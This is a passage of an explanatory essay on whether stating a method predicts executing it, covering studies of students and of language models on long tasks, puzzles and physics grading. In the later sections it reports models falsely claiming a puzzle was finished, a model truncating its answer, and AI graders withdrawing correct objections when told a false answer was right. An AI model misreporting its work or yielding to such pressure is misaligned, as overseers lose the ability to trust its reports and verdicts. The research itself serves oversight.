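Adults often know more about a calculation than they use while doing it. Braithwaite and Sprague, in *Conceptual Knowledge, Procedural Knowledge, and Metacognition in Routine and Nonroutine Problem Solving*, asked university students to think aloud while adding and multiplying fractions and decimals in twelve problems, such as 3/5 + 1/4 and 2.4 × 1.2. The researchers noted when a student used a concept, for example by considering the size of a number or turning a fraction into a decimal, and when a student showed doubt, for example by crossing out work or saying that an answer looked wrong.

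| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 138 |
| Problems on which students used a concept | 12% | 14% |
| Correct when using a concept | 73% | 82% |
| Correct when not using one | 81% | 81% |
| Correct when showing doubt | 57% | 62% |
| Correct when showing no doubt | 86% | 88% |

How often students used concepts was not significantly correlated with how many problems they got right in either study. The correlation was −0.07 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

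The concepts may still have helped students get some answers right that they would otherwise have gotten wrong, but this kind of comparison can't show how many. Students were more than twice as likely to use a concept when they were in doubt, and they were usually in doubt because they had forgotten the procedure or made a mistake. Students who remembered the procedure could just follow it.

Two students each understood something true about decimals, but only one calculated 2.3 × 0.13 correctly. The first couldn't remember the usual method, so they rewrote 0.3 as 30 hundredths and 0.13 as 13 hundredths, and correctly found that the product was 0.039. To account for the remaining 2, they doubled the result and got 0.078. They should have added 2 × 0.13 to 0.039, which gives 0.299. The second student used the usual method but wasn't sure where to put the decimal point. They settled on 0.299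 and confirmed it by reasoning that the multiplication should make the number smaller.

After the calculations, the students in the first study explained their solutions to some new problems, errors in other solutions, and steps in standard methods. They used concepts in 60% of these explanations. Of the 64 students, 63 used a concept at least once when explaining, but only 37 had done so while calculating. Asking for an explanation afterwards can therefore reveal knowledge that students did not visibly use in the calculation.

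Students who used more concepts in their explanations had calculated more accurately, with a correlation of 0.36. If both scores follow bell curves, a student in the top half for explaining has about a 62% chance of being in the top half for calculating, compared with 50% for a student chosen at random. The correlation is useful evidence about a student but weak evidence about any one answer. The researchers recorded only whether an explanation used a concept, so a muddled explanation could count as much as a good one.

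The correlation was 0.47 among the 27 students who had used no concepts while calculating. Braithwaite and Sprague infer that concepts mainly help people learn procedures, which they can later carry out without thinking about the concepts. Among the other 37 students, the correlation was 0.24, which was not significant. But the groups are so small that the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

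Outside mathematics, Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, produced a sharper separation between explaining and doing. They asked people to control computer simulations and then answer written questions about how the simulations worked. One simulation was a sugar factory, in which the player chose the number of workers each turn and tried to keep production at a target level. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give its hidden rule:

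Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁

Here Pₜ is this turn's production in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the workforce in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the previous turn's production. If the factory last made 6,000 tons, hiring 900 workers produces 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons. Keeping 900 workers for another turn brings production back to 6,000 tons. The simulation also moved production up or down by 1,000 tons on about two-thirds of turns, which made the rule harder to discover.

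Verbal instruction made Berry and Broadbent's participants better at answering questions about the systems but no better at controlling them. Their control improved when they also talked aloud while they worked, but talking aloud without instruction had no effect. People could evidently apply what they had been told, but being able to answer questions about it was not enough for them to do so.

### Doing without explaining

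Practice had the opposite effect in the same experiments. It improved people's control of the systems but not their answers to questions about them. In one experiment, the people who controlled the system better gave worse answers. Psychologists often cited these results as evidence for two separate kinds of learning, only one of which people can report.

Buchner, Funke and Berry, the last of whom had worked on the original experiments, proposed a simpler explanation for the worse answers. Each question gave a production level and a workforce, and the player had to predict the next production level. With 12 levels of each, there are 144 combinations. A player who reaches the target of 9,000 tons can hold production there with 900 workers, apart from the random changes, and so sees few of the other combinations, while a player who keeps missing the target sees many more.

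Their two experiments supported this account, but only under certain conditions. Better controllers met fewer combinations, and people who had met more combinations answered more questions correctly. The good controllers may therefore have answered badly because the questions covered situations they had never seen, and they might have been able to describe their own method well. This explains the negative correlation but doesn't obviously explain why instruction failed to improve control.

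Children can also solve equations without being able to define the equal sign. Of the 27 children who solved at least one of Rittle-Johnson and Alibali's screening problems, only 30% could define the equal sign and 33% could identify the two sides of an equation. Many of the others could probably still have explained how they got the answer. When the researchers asked children in the lesson groups how they had solved a problem, a typical correct reply was "I added 3 and 4 and 5, and then took away 3." This reply describes the method well, but a child could give it without being able to say what the equal sign means.

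Matthews and Rittle-Johnson asked children for reasons as well as methods. During practice, children who had learned a procedure used a correct one on 99% of problems but gave a conceptual reason in only 15% of their explanations. Children taught the concept used a correct procedure on 86% of problems and gave a conceptual reason in 54% of their explanations. A teacher who predicted accuracy from the reasons would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

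People can also describe a method that they didn't use. In 1998, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern published an experiment with German second-graders on problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. The answer is the first number, but many children add and subtract anyway. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes how 31 children who had not yet used this shortcut solved such problems in weekly sessions. The researchers timed the children, who said after each problem how they had got the answer.

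Some children suddenly answered too quickly to have added and subtracted, yet said they had done both. The researchers counted an answer as an unreported use of the shortcut if it came within four seconds, the child showed no sign of calculating, and the child claimed to have calculated. Almost 90% of children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported using it. They averaged 12 seconds per problem on the three problems before their first unreported use, and less than 3 seconds on the problem where it occurred. The four-second limit is somewhat arbitrary, but a child is unlikely to become four times faster at arithmetic from one problem to the next.

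Siegler and Stern found that when every problem in a practice session allowed the shortcut, 80% of children reported it within five problems of first using it, so they had the vocabulary to describe it. In a computer model that Siegler later helped to build, a child can report a strategy only when the number of times they have used it, multiplied by the time it takes, passes a threshold. A strategy that takes a second or two must be used several times before the child can report it.

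In the meantime, these children gave right answers and described a method that would have produced them, but they had used a different one. A teacher who had only the answer and the explanation could not have noticed the mismatch. Being able to report the shortcut also didn't guarantee that a child knew when to use it. Children who had practised only on problems where the shortcut worked went on to apply it more often to problems where it didn't.

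### Why better explainers still learn more

Other research seems to favour the premise. In *Self-explanations*, Chi, Bassok and colleagues (1989) recorded what college students said while studying worked examples in a physics textbook. The stronger students produced many explanations of their own, working out when each step in a solution was appropriate. Only eight students took part, but researchers have since found in many subjects that better explainers learn more. They call the benefit of explaining material to oneself the self-explanation effect.

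Explaining can cause learning, which researchers test by prompting some learners to explain and comparing them with others. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, combined such studies and found small to moderate immediate improvements in procedures, concepts and transfer. They were less sure that prompting reliably helps in classrooms. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarizes a wider 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues. Prompting raised scores by an average of 0.48 standard deviations in 20 studies where learners solved problems, and by 0.79 in 14 studies where they read a text.

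The benefit might come from producing an explanation or simply from having one. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* notes that early studies could not separate the two, because they compared learners who explained with learners who had no explanation at all. Its own preliminary results favoured explanations that students produced themselves over ones that instructors supplied. But when Matthews and Rittle-Johnson gave 48 children a concept lesson and prompted only some of them to explain, they found no effect of the prompts.

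Even when explaining causes learning, a teacher can infer little from that about whether the answer a pupil has just given is correct. The prompting studies measure later improvement, and a pupil may explain a wrong answer, notice something odd about it, and do better the following week.

Explanations can also indicate what a person knows. In Matthews and Rittle-Johnson's first experiment, children who gave conceptual reasons more often during practice did better later on both familiar and changed problems. With prior knowledge and lesson type controlled for, the frequency of these reasons accounted for 19% of the remaining variation in performance on familiar problems and 27% on changed ones. How often children recited solution steps did not predict their performance on familiar problems.

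However, the concept lesson more than tripled the share of explanations that gave a conceptual reason, but children who had it solved problems no better than those who had the procedure lesson. A good reason helps identify the stronger learner among children who had the same lesson, but when children had different lessons, it may mostly reflect which lesson they had. A teacher learns less from hearing a pupil say "both sides must be equal" if the class has been drilled in saying it.

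Finally, an explanation can be a report of how somebody got an answer. Siegler and Stern found that children can give a wrong report even when they are capable of giving the right one. People who explain well can learn more, and know more on average, but still not report accurately how they solved a particular problem. The findings about students' calculations are consistent with this, because a student may learn a procedure by explaining it, practise until it is automatic, and then use it without the reasoning that helped them learn it.

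### Whether the tests measure two kinds of knowledge

Many claims that people can explain a method without being able to carry it out, or carry it out without being able to explain it, depend on comparing scores on two tests. The scores may differ because people have two kinds of knowledge, or because one test is harder, less reliable, or more dependent on vocabulary. Schneider and Stern (2010), in *The Developmental Relations Between Conceptual and Procedural Knowledge*, investigated this problem using eight common tests of decimals, four meant to measure conceptual knowledge and four meant to measure procedural knowledge.

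In their first study, 84 fifth-graders received a concept lesson, practised placing decimals on a number line, or did an unrelated task about elephants. Two of the tests gave the results the researchers expected.

| Average score before and after | Concept lesson | Number-line practice | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 16.5% → 27.0% | 20.4% → 21.8% | 12.0% → 15.4% |
| Accuracy on the number line | 54.8% → 66.1% | 56.5% → 83.5% | 51.2% → 65.0% |

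The concept lesson improved children's explanations but improved their accuracy no more than the unrelated task did. Practice improved accuracy and barely changed their explanations. The type of lesson made no significant difference on the other six tests, including comparing the sizes of decimals, which is supposed to measure concepts, and speed on the number line, which is supposed to measure procedures. If the researchers had used only the explanation and accuracy tests, they would have concluded that they had taught one kind of knowledge without the other.

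Their second study tested 205 children three times. If four tests measure the same kind of knowledge, a common factor should explain most of the variation in their scores, but it explained only 14% to 49%. The estimated factors for concepts and procedures also correlated at 0.93 or more, so the researchers could not tell whether the tests measured two kinds of knowledge or one. Whether knowledge of concepts seemed to improve knowledge of procedures, or the reverse, depended on which pair of tests they compared.

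Unreliable tests can also make two abilities look more separate than they are. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the first round, written explanations and number-line accuracy correlated at 0.28. Correcting for measurement error raises this to about 0.43, if each test's internal consistency (0.52 for explanations, 0.82 for the number line) is used as its reliability. In the third round, the same correction raises the correlation from 0.51 to about 0.75. Schneider and Stern suspect that the explanation test had low consistency because its questions covered different topics. If so, the correction is too large. Still, a low correlation between explaining and doing is weak evidence that the two are separate.

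Their results cast more doubt on broad claims about two kinds of knowledge than on simple observations. Some children could solve an equation but not define the equal sign, however psychologists classify those abilities. Most of these studies relate explanations on one task to performance on another, which is a more serious limitation for judging a pupil's answer. They don't report how often good explanations accompany right and wrong answers to the same problem, which a teacher would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

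### What a teacher can infer

If a pupil solves 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ and explains, "The left side is 12, so I need the number that makes 12 with 3," the teacher can be fairly confident that the answer is right, because the method is correct and the remaining arithmetic is easy. The teacher should be less confident when the calculation is longer or harder. The students in Braithwaite and Sprague's first study got 93% of decimal additions right but only 60% of decimal multiplications, although nearly all of them could use concepts to explain arithmetic of this sort. A pupil who explains the method for 2.3 × 0.13 well could still easily get the answer wrong, so the teacher should check it.

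A pupil's poor explanation is not a strong reason to reject their answer. The pupil may have followed a reliable procedure without understanding it, or found a shortcut they can't yet describe. The teacher should still ask about the method, since some pupils reach right answers through misconceptions.

Signs of doubt can be more informative than the concepts a student mentions. On routine problems in Braithwaite and Sprague's first study, the odds that an answer was right were about 4 to 1 overall, but only about 1.3 to 1 when the student showed doubt. In the second study, 105 students also tried puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. On these puzzles, students were right 39% of the time when they showed doubt and 26% when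 they showed none. A confident, fluent explanation is therefore a better sign of a right answer on a calculation the class has practised than on a puzzle it has never seen.

The best evidence of whether a pupil will get the next problem right is how the pupil does on another problem. A pupil who says "There's a 3 on both sides, so I added 4 and 5" has given a correct method and answer, but may have learned only that trick. The teacher can check by asking for the missing number in 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 6, where the trick doesn't work because no number appears on both sides.

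## Stating a method and carrying it out in language models

It is less safe to assume that a system that can state the right method can also carry it out when the task is long, because one uncorrected mistake can spoil the answer. A pupil who explains how to multiply 2.3 by 0.13 has only a few steps to carry out, while a language model may have thousands.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p regardless of how the other steps went, and that any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the whole task is then:

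probability of success = pⁿ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

length = ln(s) / ln(p)

Setting s to 0.5 gives the even-odds length, at which success and failure are equally likely.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Even-odds length |
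|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Stating the method perfectly does not change these figures. Suppose a model always states the right method and gets 99% of steps right. A grader who judges its 100-step answers by the method alone will accept all of them, though only about 37 in every hundred are right. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance is 1, because the grader accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A wrong method is more informative, because a model that follows one will rarely reach the right answer.

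The formula is only a starting point, since models can correct their own errors. If a model corrects nine in ten of its errors, its accuracy per step effectively goes from 99% to 99.9%, and its success rate on 100-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%.

Mistakes can also cluster. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of the problems and 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is still 99%, but it solves 57% of 100-step problems instead of 37%, because its mistakes are concentrated in fewer problems.

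A model that can run code may avoid the problem. It writes a program and a computer carries out the steps, so success depends on whether the program is correct and hardly at all on the number of steps.

### Models that already have the plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution on its own by giving models everything else they needed. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

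Most of the models got the first total right almost every time. But when they answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which the formula does not allow for. To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and making models larger did not fix this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have the problem, even when every answer in the history was wrong.

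Reasoning first also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of numbers each model could add while getting at least 80% of the totals right. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held, GPT-5 would make about one uncorrected mistake in every 9,800 steps. These were leading models in September 2025, so the leading models now can probably add longer lists.

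Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models complete arithmetic procedures, with no tools. One of the shortest starts from S1 = 8 and S2 = 7:

- S3 = S1 + S2
- S4 = S3 − S2
- S5 = S4 − S2
- S6 = S4 − S2
- S7 = S2 + S5

The answer is the last value, 8. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. The best model overall, gpt-oss-120b, was right 60% of the time, and the worst, Mistral-7B-Instruct, 1.5%.

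The formula fits these averages badly. An accuracy of 63% on five steps implies about 91% per step. At that rate a model would almost never complete 95 steps, yet one in five answers to problems of that length was right. Clustering explains much of the difference. The averages combine models that nearly always fail with models that often succeed. They also combine addition and subtraction with multiplication and division, on which accuracy was 35 percentage points lower.

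Some failures also had little to do with execution. Answers had to match to three decimal places, although the typical answer to a multiplication procedure had more than 30 digits. The prompt also gave contradictory instructions, to show all the intermediate steps and to give only the final answer. Outputs with no readable answer made up 29% of failures on the shortest procedures and 43% on the longest. But even when every intermediate value was below 100, accuracy fell from 60% on procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% on those of 85 to 95 steps.

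Panda and colleagues also checked the written steps of the ten models that usually showed their working. On average, these models completed 89% of the steps before their first mistake on 5-step procedures, and 28% on 95-step procedures. Most first mistakes were arithmetic slips, but the share that came from losing track of the procedure, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, grew from 23% to 36% as procedures got longer.

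Procedures were harder when their steps could use values from further back in the sequence. Among outputs that showed their working on mixed operations, accuracy was 32% when steps used only the most recent value and the second starting number, and 22% when they could use any of the last seven values.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment on this question uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for 8 disks and 1,048,575 for 20.

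Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and checked every move with a simulator. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same point. The same thing happened with a puzzle about jumping checkers. If the models had been failing because they didn't know the method, the algorithm should have helped.

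Claude's mistakes did not follow the formula either. With 10 disks, its first wrong move came around move 100, but with 12 disks it came before move 50. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models were cutting long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But at Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and the failures began well below that. Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move also came early, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks. A model shortening its answer would stop or abbreviate, so an illegal move at that point looks like a mistake.

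Lawsen was also right that another puzzle, River Crossing, included impossible cases. In it, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original study counted these cases as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them, and pointed out that models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs need only 11 moves.

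In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only the solvable versions of River Crossing. It reliably solved crossings with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and struggled most with four or five pairs when the boat held three. The hard part was evidently finding a solution rather than writing out a long one, so we can learn little about execution from these results. On the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for the moves in short batches to rule out output limits as the cause of failure, and Gemini still began to fail at about eight disks.

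Smaller steps and error correction can remove that barrier. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. Each call to the model supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move. The researchers repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If each vote is independently right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by k votes is:

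1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The model got about one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate (p = 0.999), with k = 3, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion steps, so the whole million-move solution has a 99.9% chance of being right. Without voting, that chance would be practically zero.

Voting depends on the votes going wrong at different steps. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on the same step more often than chance would predict, particularly when the researchers kept very long responses and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such responses reduced these shared errors, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

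Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. A program states the method in a form that a computer can carry out, so if the program is right, the answer will be too.

Shojaee and colleagues object that a model's use of tools doesn't show whether the model itself can reason. This justifies excluding tools from a study of reasoning, but an overseer mainly needs to know whether the answer is right. The overseer should still confirm that the program ran, because a model that only predicts the program's output is carrying out the steps itself.

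### Defining a concept and using it

A model can also explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it on a short task. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when asked to write in it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

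The models' definitions were correct 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked to tell examples from non-examples, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the share of wrong answers so that guessing scores 1.

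These failure rates are high, but they don't show how much a grader can learn from a correct definition. That would require comparing them with the failure rate after incorrect definitions, and only about 13 of the 224 definitions were incorrect. The researchers also did not give people the same tasks. They argue from examples that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes.

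The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the only one that reasons at length before answering, did no better overall than the rest. It made somewhat fewer mistakes when classifying examples and more when editing them.

In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had five models each explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions based on the explanation, and later answer those questions without seeing the explanation. The models did worse on their own questions than on MMLU-Pro, an established test covering the same subjects. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that models can explain concepts better than they can answer questions about them.

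The comparison is weak evidence for that. A model's own questions could have several correct options, and the model had to choose all of them and no others, whereas MMLU-Pro questions have one correct option. Each model also wrote its own answer key, so a wrong explanation could cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

The paper's abstract calls the correlation between scores on the two tests strong, but it is 0.36, so one score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other. The experiment shows that a model's two answers can conflict, but not which one is wrong.

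### Whether the gap is built in

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the gap between explaining a method and carrying it out comes from how language models are built and trained. When asked to compare 9.9 with 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly and illustrated it with a correct comparison of the same two numbers.

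In Zhang's explanation, a model's representation of a symbol blends the contexts in which the symbol appeared during training, so its representation of 9.11 may combine a decimal with a software version. Zhang also argues that the parts of the network that must produce new values can only approximate exact operations, and that training a model to predict the next token does nothing to connect the instructions it can state with the calculations it performs. Zhang concludes that such models cannot carry out methods reliably and that larger ones will have the same problem.

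Later results support this only for models that must answer immediately. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably complete even four steps without writing out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture but reasons before answering, completed more than 100 steps, so architecture alone cannot explain V3's failure.

Zhang also cites a theoretical result consistent with this. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can solve a much wider class of problems if it writes intermediate steps than if it must produce the answer in one pass.

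Zhang analyzes only models without tools or explicit reasoning steps, both of which he treats as workarounds, and leaves testing reasoning models to future work. The workarounds have proved very effective, as GPT-5's 2,176 additions and GPT-4.1-mini's million moves show. They don't work automatically, since a model with a calculator must still enter the right numbers in the right order.

A weaker version of Zhang's claim still holds, which is that a model may explain a procedure well but fail to follow it. As models improve, this happens less often on tasks of a given length. More of their answers are therefore right, but a well-stated method is no better an indication of which ones are right.

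### Plans and records of execution

The explanation a grader reads may be a plan or a record of execution. A plan states what to do, such as "look up each word and add its number to the total". A record gives the result of every step, so the grader can check each one for a mistake.

The data from Panda and colleagues allow a comparison of plans and records. Every model had the correct plan in its prompt, so the plan had a likelihood ratio of 1. The researchers used a program to check whether each value in a record followed from the model's own earlier values. The table, calculated from their published percentages, counts a record as clean if every step passes.

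| Model | Right answers with a clean record | Wrong answers with a clean record | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 63% | 4% | 16 |
| Magistral-Small | 61% | 9% | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67% | 14% | 5 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 71% | 24% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |

For the first four models, having every step pass the program's check was useful evidence that the answer was right, but not proof. This was partly because the program allowed errors of 0.1% at each step, while the final answer had to match to three decimal places. Some right answers also had steps that failed the check, sometimes only because the model had rounded too coarsely.

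DeepSeek-V3.2 is different because it hardly ever got a step wrong. Its figures cover only 13 of the 55 problem sets, and 95% of its records on those had no wrong steps. Most of its wrong answers must therefore have had another cause, such as rounding or a missing final answer, so checking the steps could not reveal them.

A grader also needs to compare the result at the end of the record with the model's answer. On the five-step procedure shown earlier, Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 12, worked correctly through every step to reach 8, and then answered 12 again.

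Some outputs that look complete are not. Among outputs with the right number of visible steps, only 37% had every step right, and 9% gave values for fewer than half of the steps. Some models copied the instructions without calculating anything.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The small model Qwen3-4B made 22 correct moves and then put a larger disk on a smaller one. It then generated more invalid moves and, on line 63, a statement that all the disks had reached the last peg. A grader who read only the beginning and the end might accept this solution, but seven disks take at least 127 moves, so anyone who knew that could reject it without checking individual moves.

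Checking a long record by hand is a long task, so the formula applies to graders too. A grader who wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps will reject 63% of flawless 100-step records. Shojaee and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulator that replays the moves and checks each one against the rules, but this works only when the rules are precise enough for a program to apply.

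## Right answers reached by unsound reasoning

If a simulator accepts every move in a Tower of Hanoi solution and finds all the disks on the last peg, the solution is right. Similarly, if a written argument is complete and every step is sound, its answer is right. But a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because unsound steps can also lead to one. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes. This leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong.

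The second premise of the case for grading explanations is that good reasoning and right answers go together. Logic can establish part of this, but how often flawed reasoning still leads to a right answer is an empirical question. The more often it does, the less an overseer can conclude about an answer from a bad grade on its explanation.

### A perfect checker of physics solutions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempt 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in many subjects. The models wrote their solutions in numbered steps. For each of the 237 solutions, the researchers recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. They planted no errors in the solutions. An omitted proof did not count as an error,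 and neither did an approach that the model tried and dropped, unless the model made a false claim while trying it.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

The zero is there by definition, since a wrong final answer is itself a false claim.

A perfect checker of reasoning would accept the 130 clean solutions, all of which have right answers. It would reject the other 107, of which 24 (22%) have right answers. Across all the solutions, 65% have right answers, so either verdict would be very informative to an overseer. But an overseer who discarded every rejected solution would lose 16% of the right answers.

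Most of those 24 solutions were better than the label suggests. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven made a false claim about a side issue, and seven contained a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the answer. Only two contained an error that undermined the argument for the answer. One question asked which way a resonance frequency moves when a violinist fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the frequency falls for a different reason, which is the mute's added mass. The other question asked how many values in a calculated series lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of the values were identical, but they are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

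A more lenient checker could reject only solutions whose argument fails to support the answer. It would reject 85 solutions, two of which have right answers. By this standard, the premise holds up very well, at least for these models and questions.

The labels are too uncertain to establish the exact rate. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two AI models annotated all of them by debating each one. The two methods agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time, and when both identified a faulty step, it was the same step only about half the time. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers. The reviewers also had the answer key, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors behind right answers.

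### What eight AI graders achieved

Yeadon and colleagues then gave the solutions to eight AI graders, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5. Each grader received the question and the solution and had to determine whether the solution contained an error, and where. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions a grader flagged and the share of clean ones it passed. It averaged 0.637 across the graders, compared with 0.5 for guessing. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.525 because it flagged nearly everything, and Fable 5 scored 0.844.

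The average grader passed about 63% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. By a rough estimate from the published averages, a pass raised the chance that the answer was right from 65% to about 77%, or to about 91% with Fable 5 as the grader. The experiment had no answer-only baseline, though, so much of this increase could have come from graders solving the problem themselves rather than following the steps.

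In another condition, the researchers gave the graders the right answer, told them it was correct, and warned them that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. The percentages of flagged solutions below are approximate and were calculated from the published averages.

| | Without the answer | With the trusted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Flawed solutions with wrong answers flagged | 65% | 95% |
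| Flawed solutions with right answers flagged | 52% | 44% |
| Balanced accuracy, right answers only | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| Exact first false step named | 26% | 38% |

The trusted answer helped the graders catch solutions with a wrong final answer, but it did not clearly help them find errors in the working behind a right one. The fall from 52% to 44% could be chance, since it is based on only 24 solutions. A rule that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose answer differed from the trusted one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.888, well above the average grader's, but it would miss every error behind a right answer.

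In the most revealing test, seven of the graders again saw solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but the prompt presented that answer as known to be correct. They flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when they had no answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of them when given no answer and 19% when given the false one.

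The graders also dropped correct objections. In 177 cases, a grader that had not been shown an answer correctly identified the first false step. The graders passed 98 of these solutions when shown the false answer, but only 2 when shown the true one.

Yeadon and colleagues also did the reverse, supplying a false answer that conflicted with a correct solution. Flagging rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags were on an intermediate step rather than the conclusion. An overseer reading such a verdict would see an apparently specific diagnosis of a mistake that didn't exist.

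In this collection, 84% of the solutions with right answers were clean, so a grader has good reason to drop a vague doubt on learning that the answer is right. The grader has less reason to withdraw an objection to a particular equation, because a right final answer doesn't make a false equation true.

False official answers also occur outside experiments. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had an official answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They dropped some of these questions and corrected the rest. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), in which experts re-marked several physics benchmarks, also describes many cases where a model's solution was correct and the reference solution was not. Such errors can make good reasoning appear to accompany a wrong answer when the model's answer is actually correct.

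### Flawed solutions that all end correctly

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, designed a test in which checking the answer is no help. They call it VAIR, for valid answer, invalid reasoning. They took mathematics problems with good solutions and damaged the reasoning in one of four ways while keeping the original answer:

- Missing premise: the problem no longer states a fact that the solution uses.
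- Shuffled reasoning: the steps are in random order.
- Missing reasoning: the solution lacks an essential step.
- Circular reasoning: the solution asserts the answer in empty or tautological terms.

Nine reasoning models and 195 American adults graded these solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. They also solved problems and graded two kinds of ordinary solution for comparison.

| Share correct | People | Models |
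|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Grading sound solutions with right answers | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
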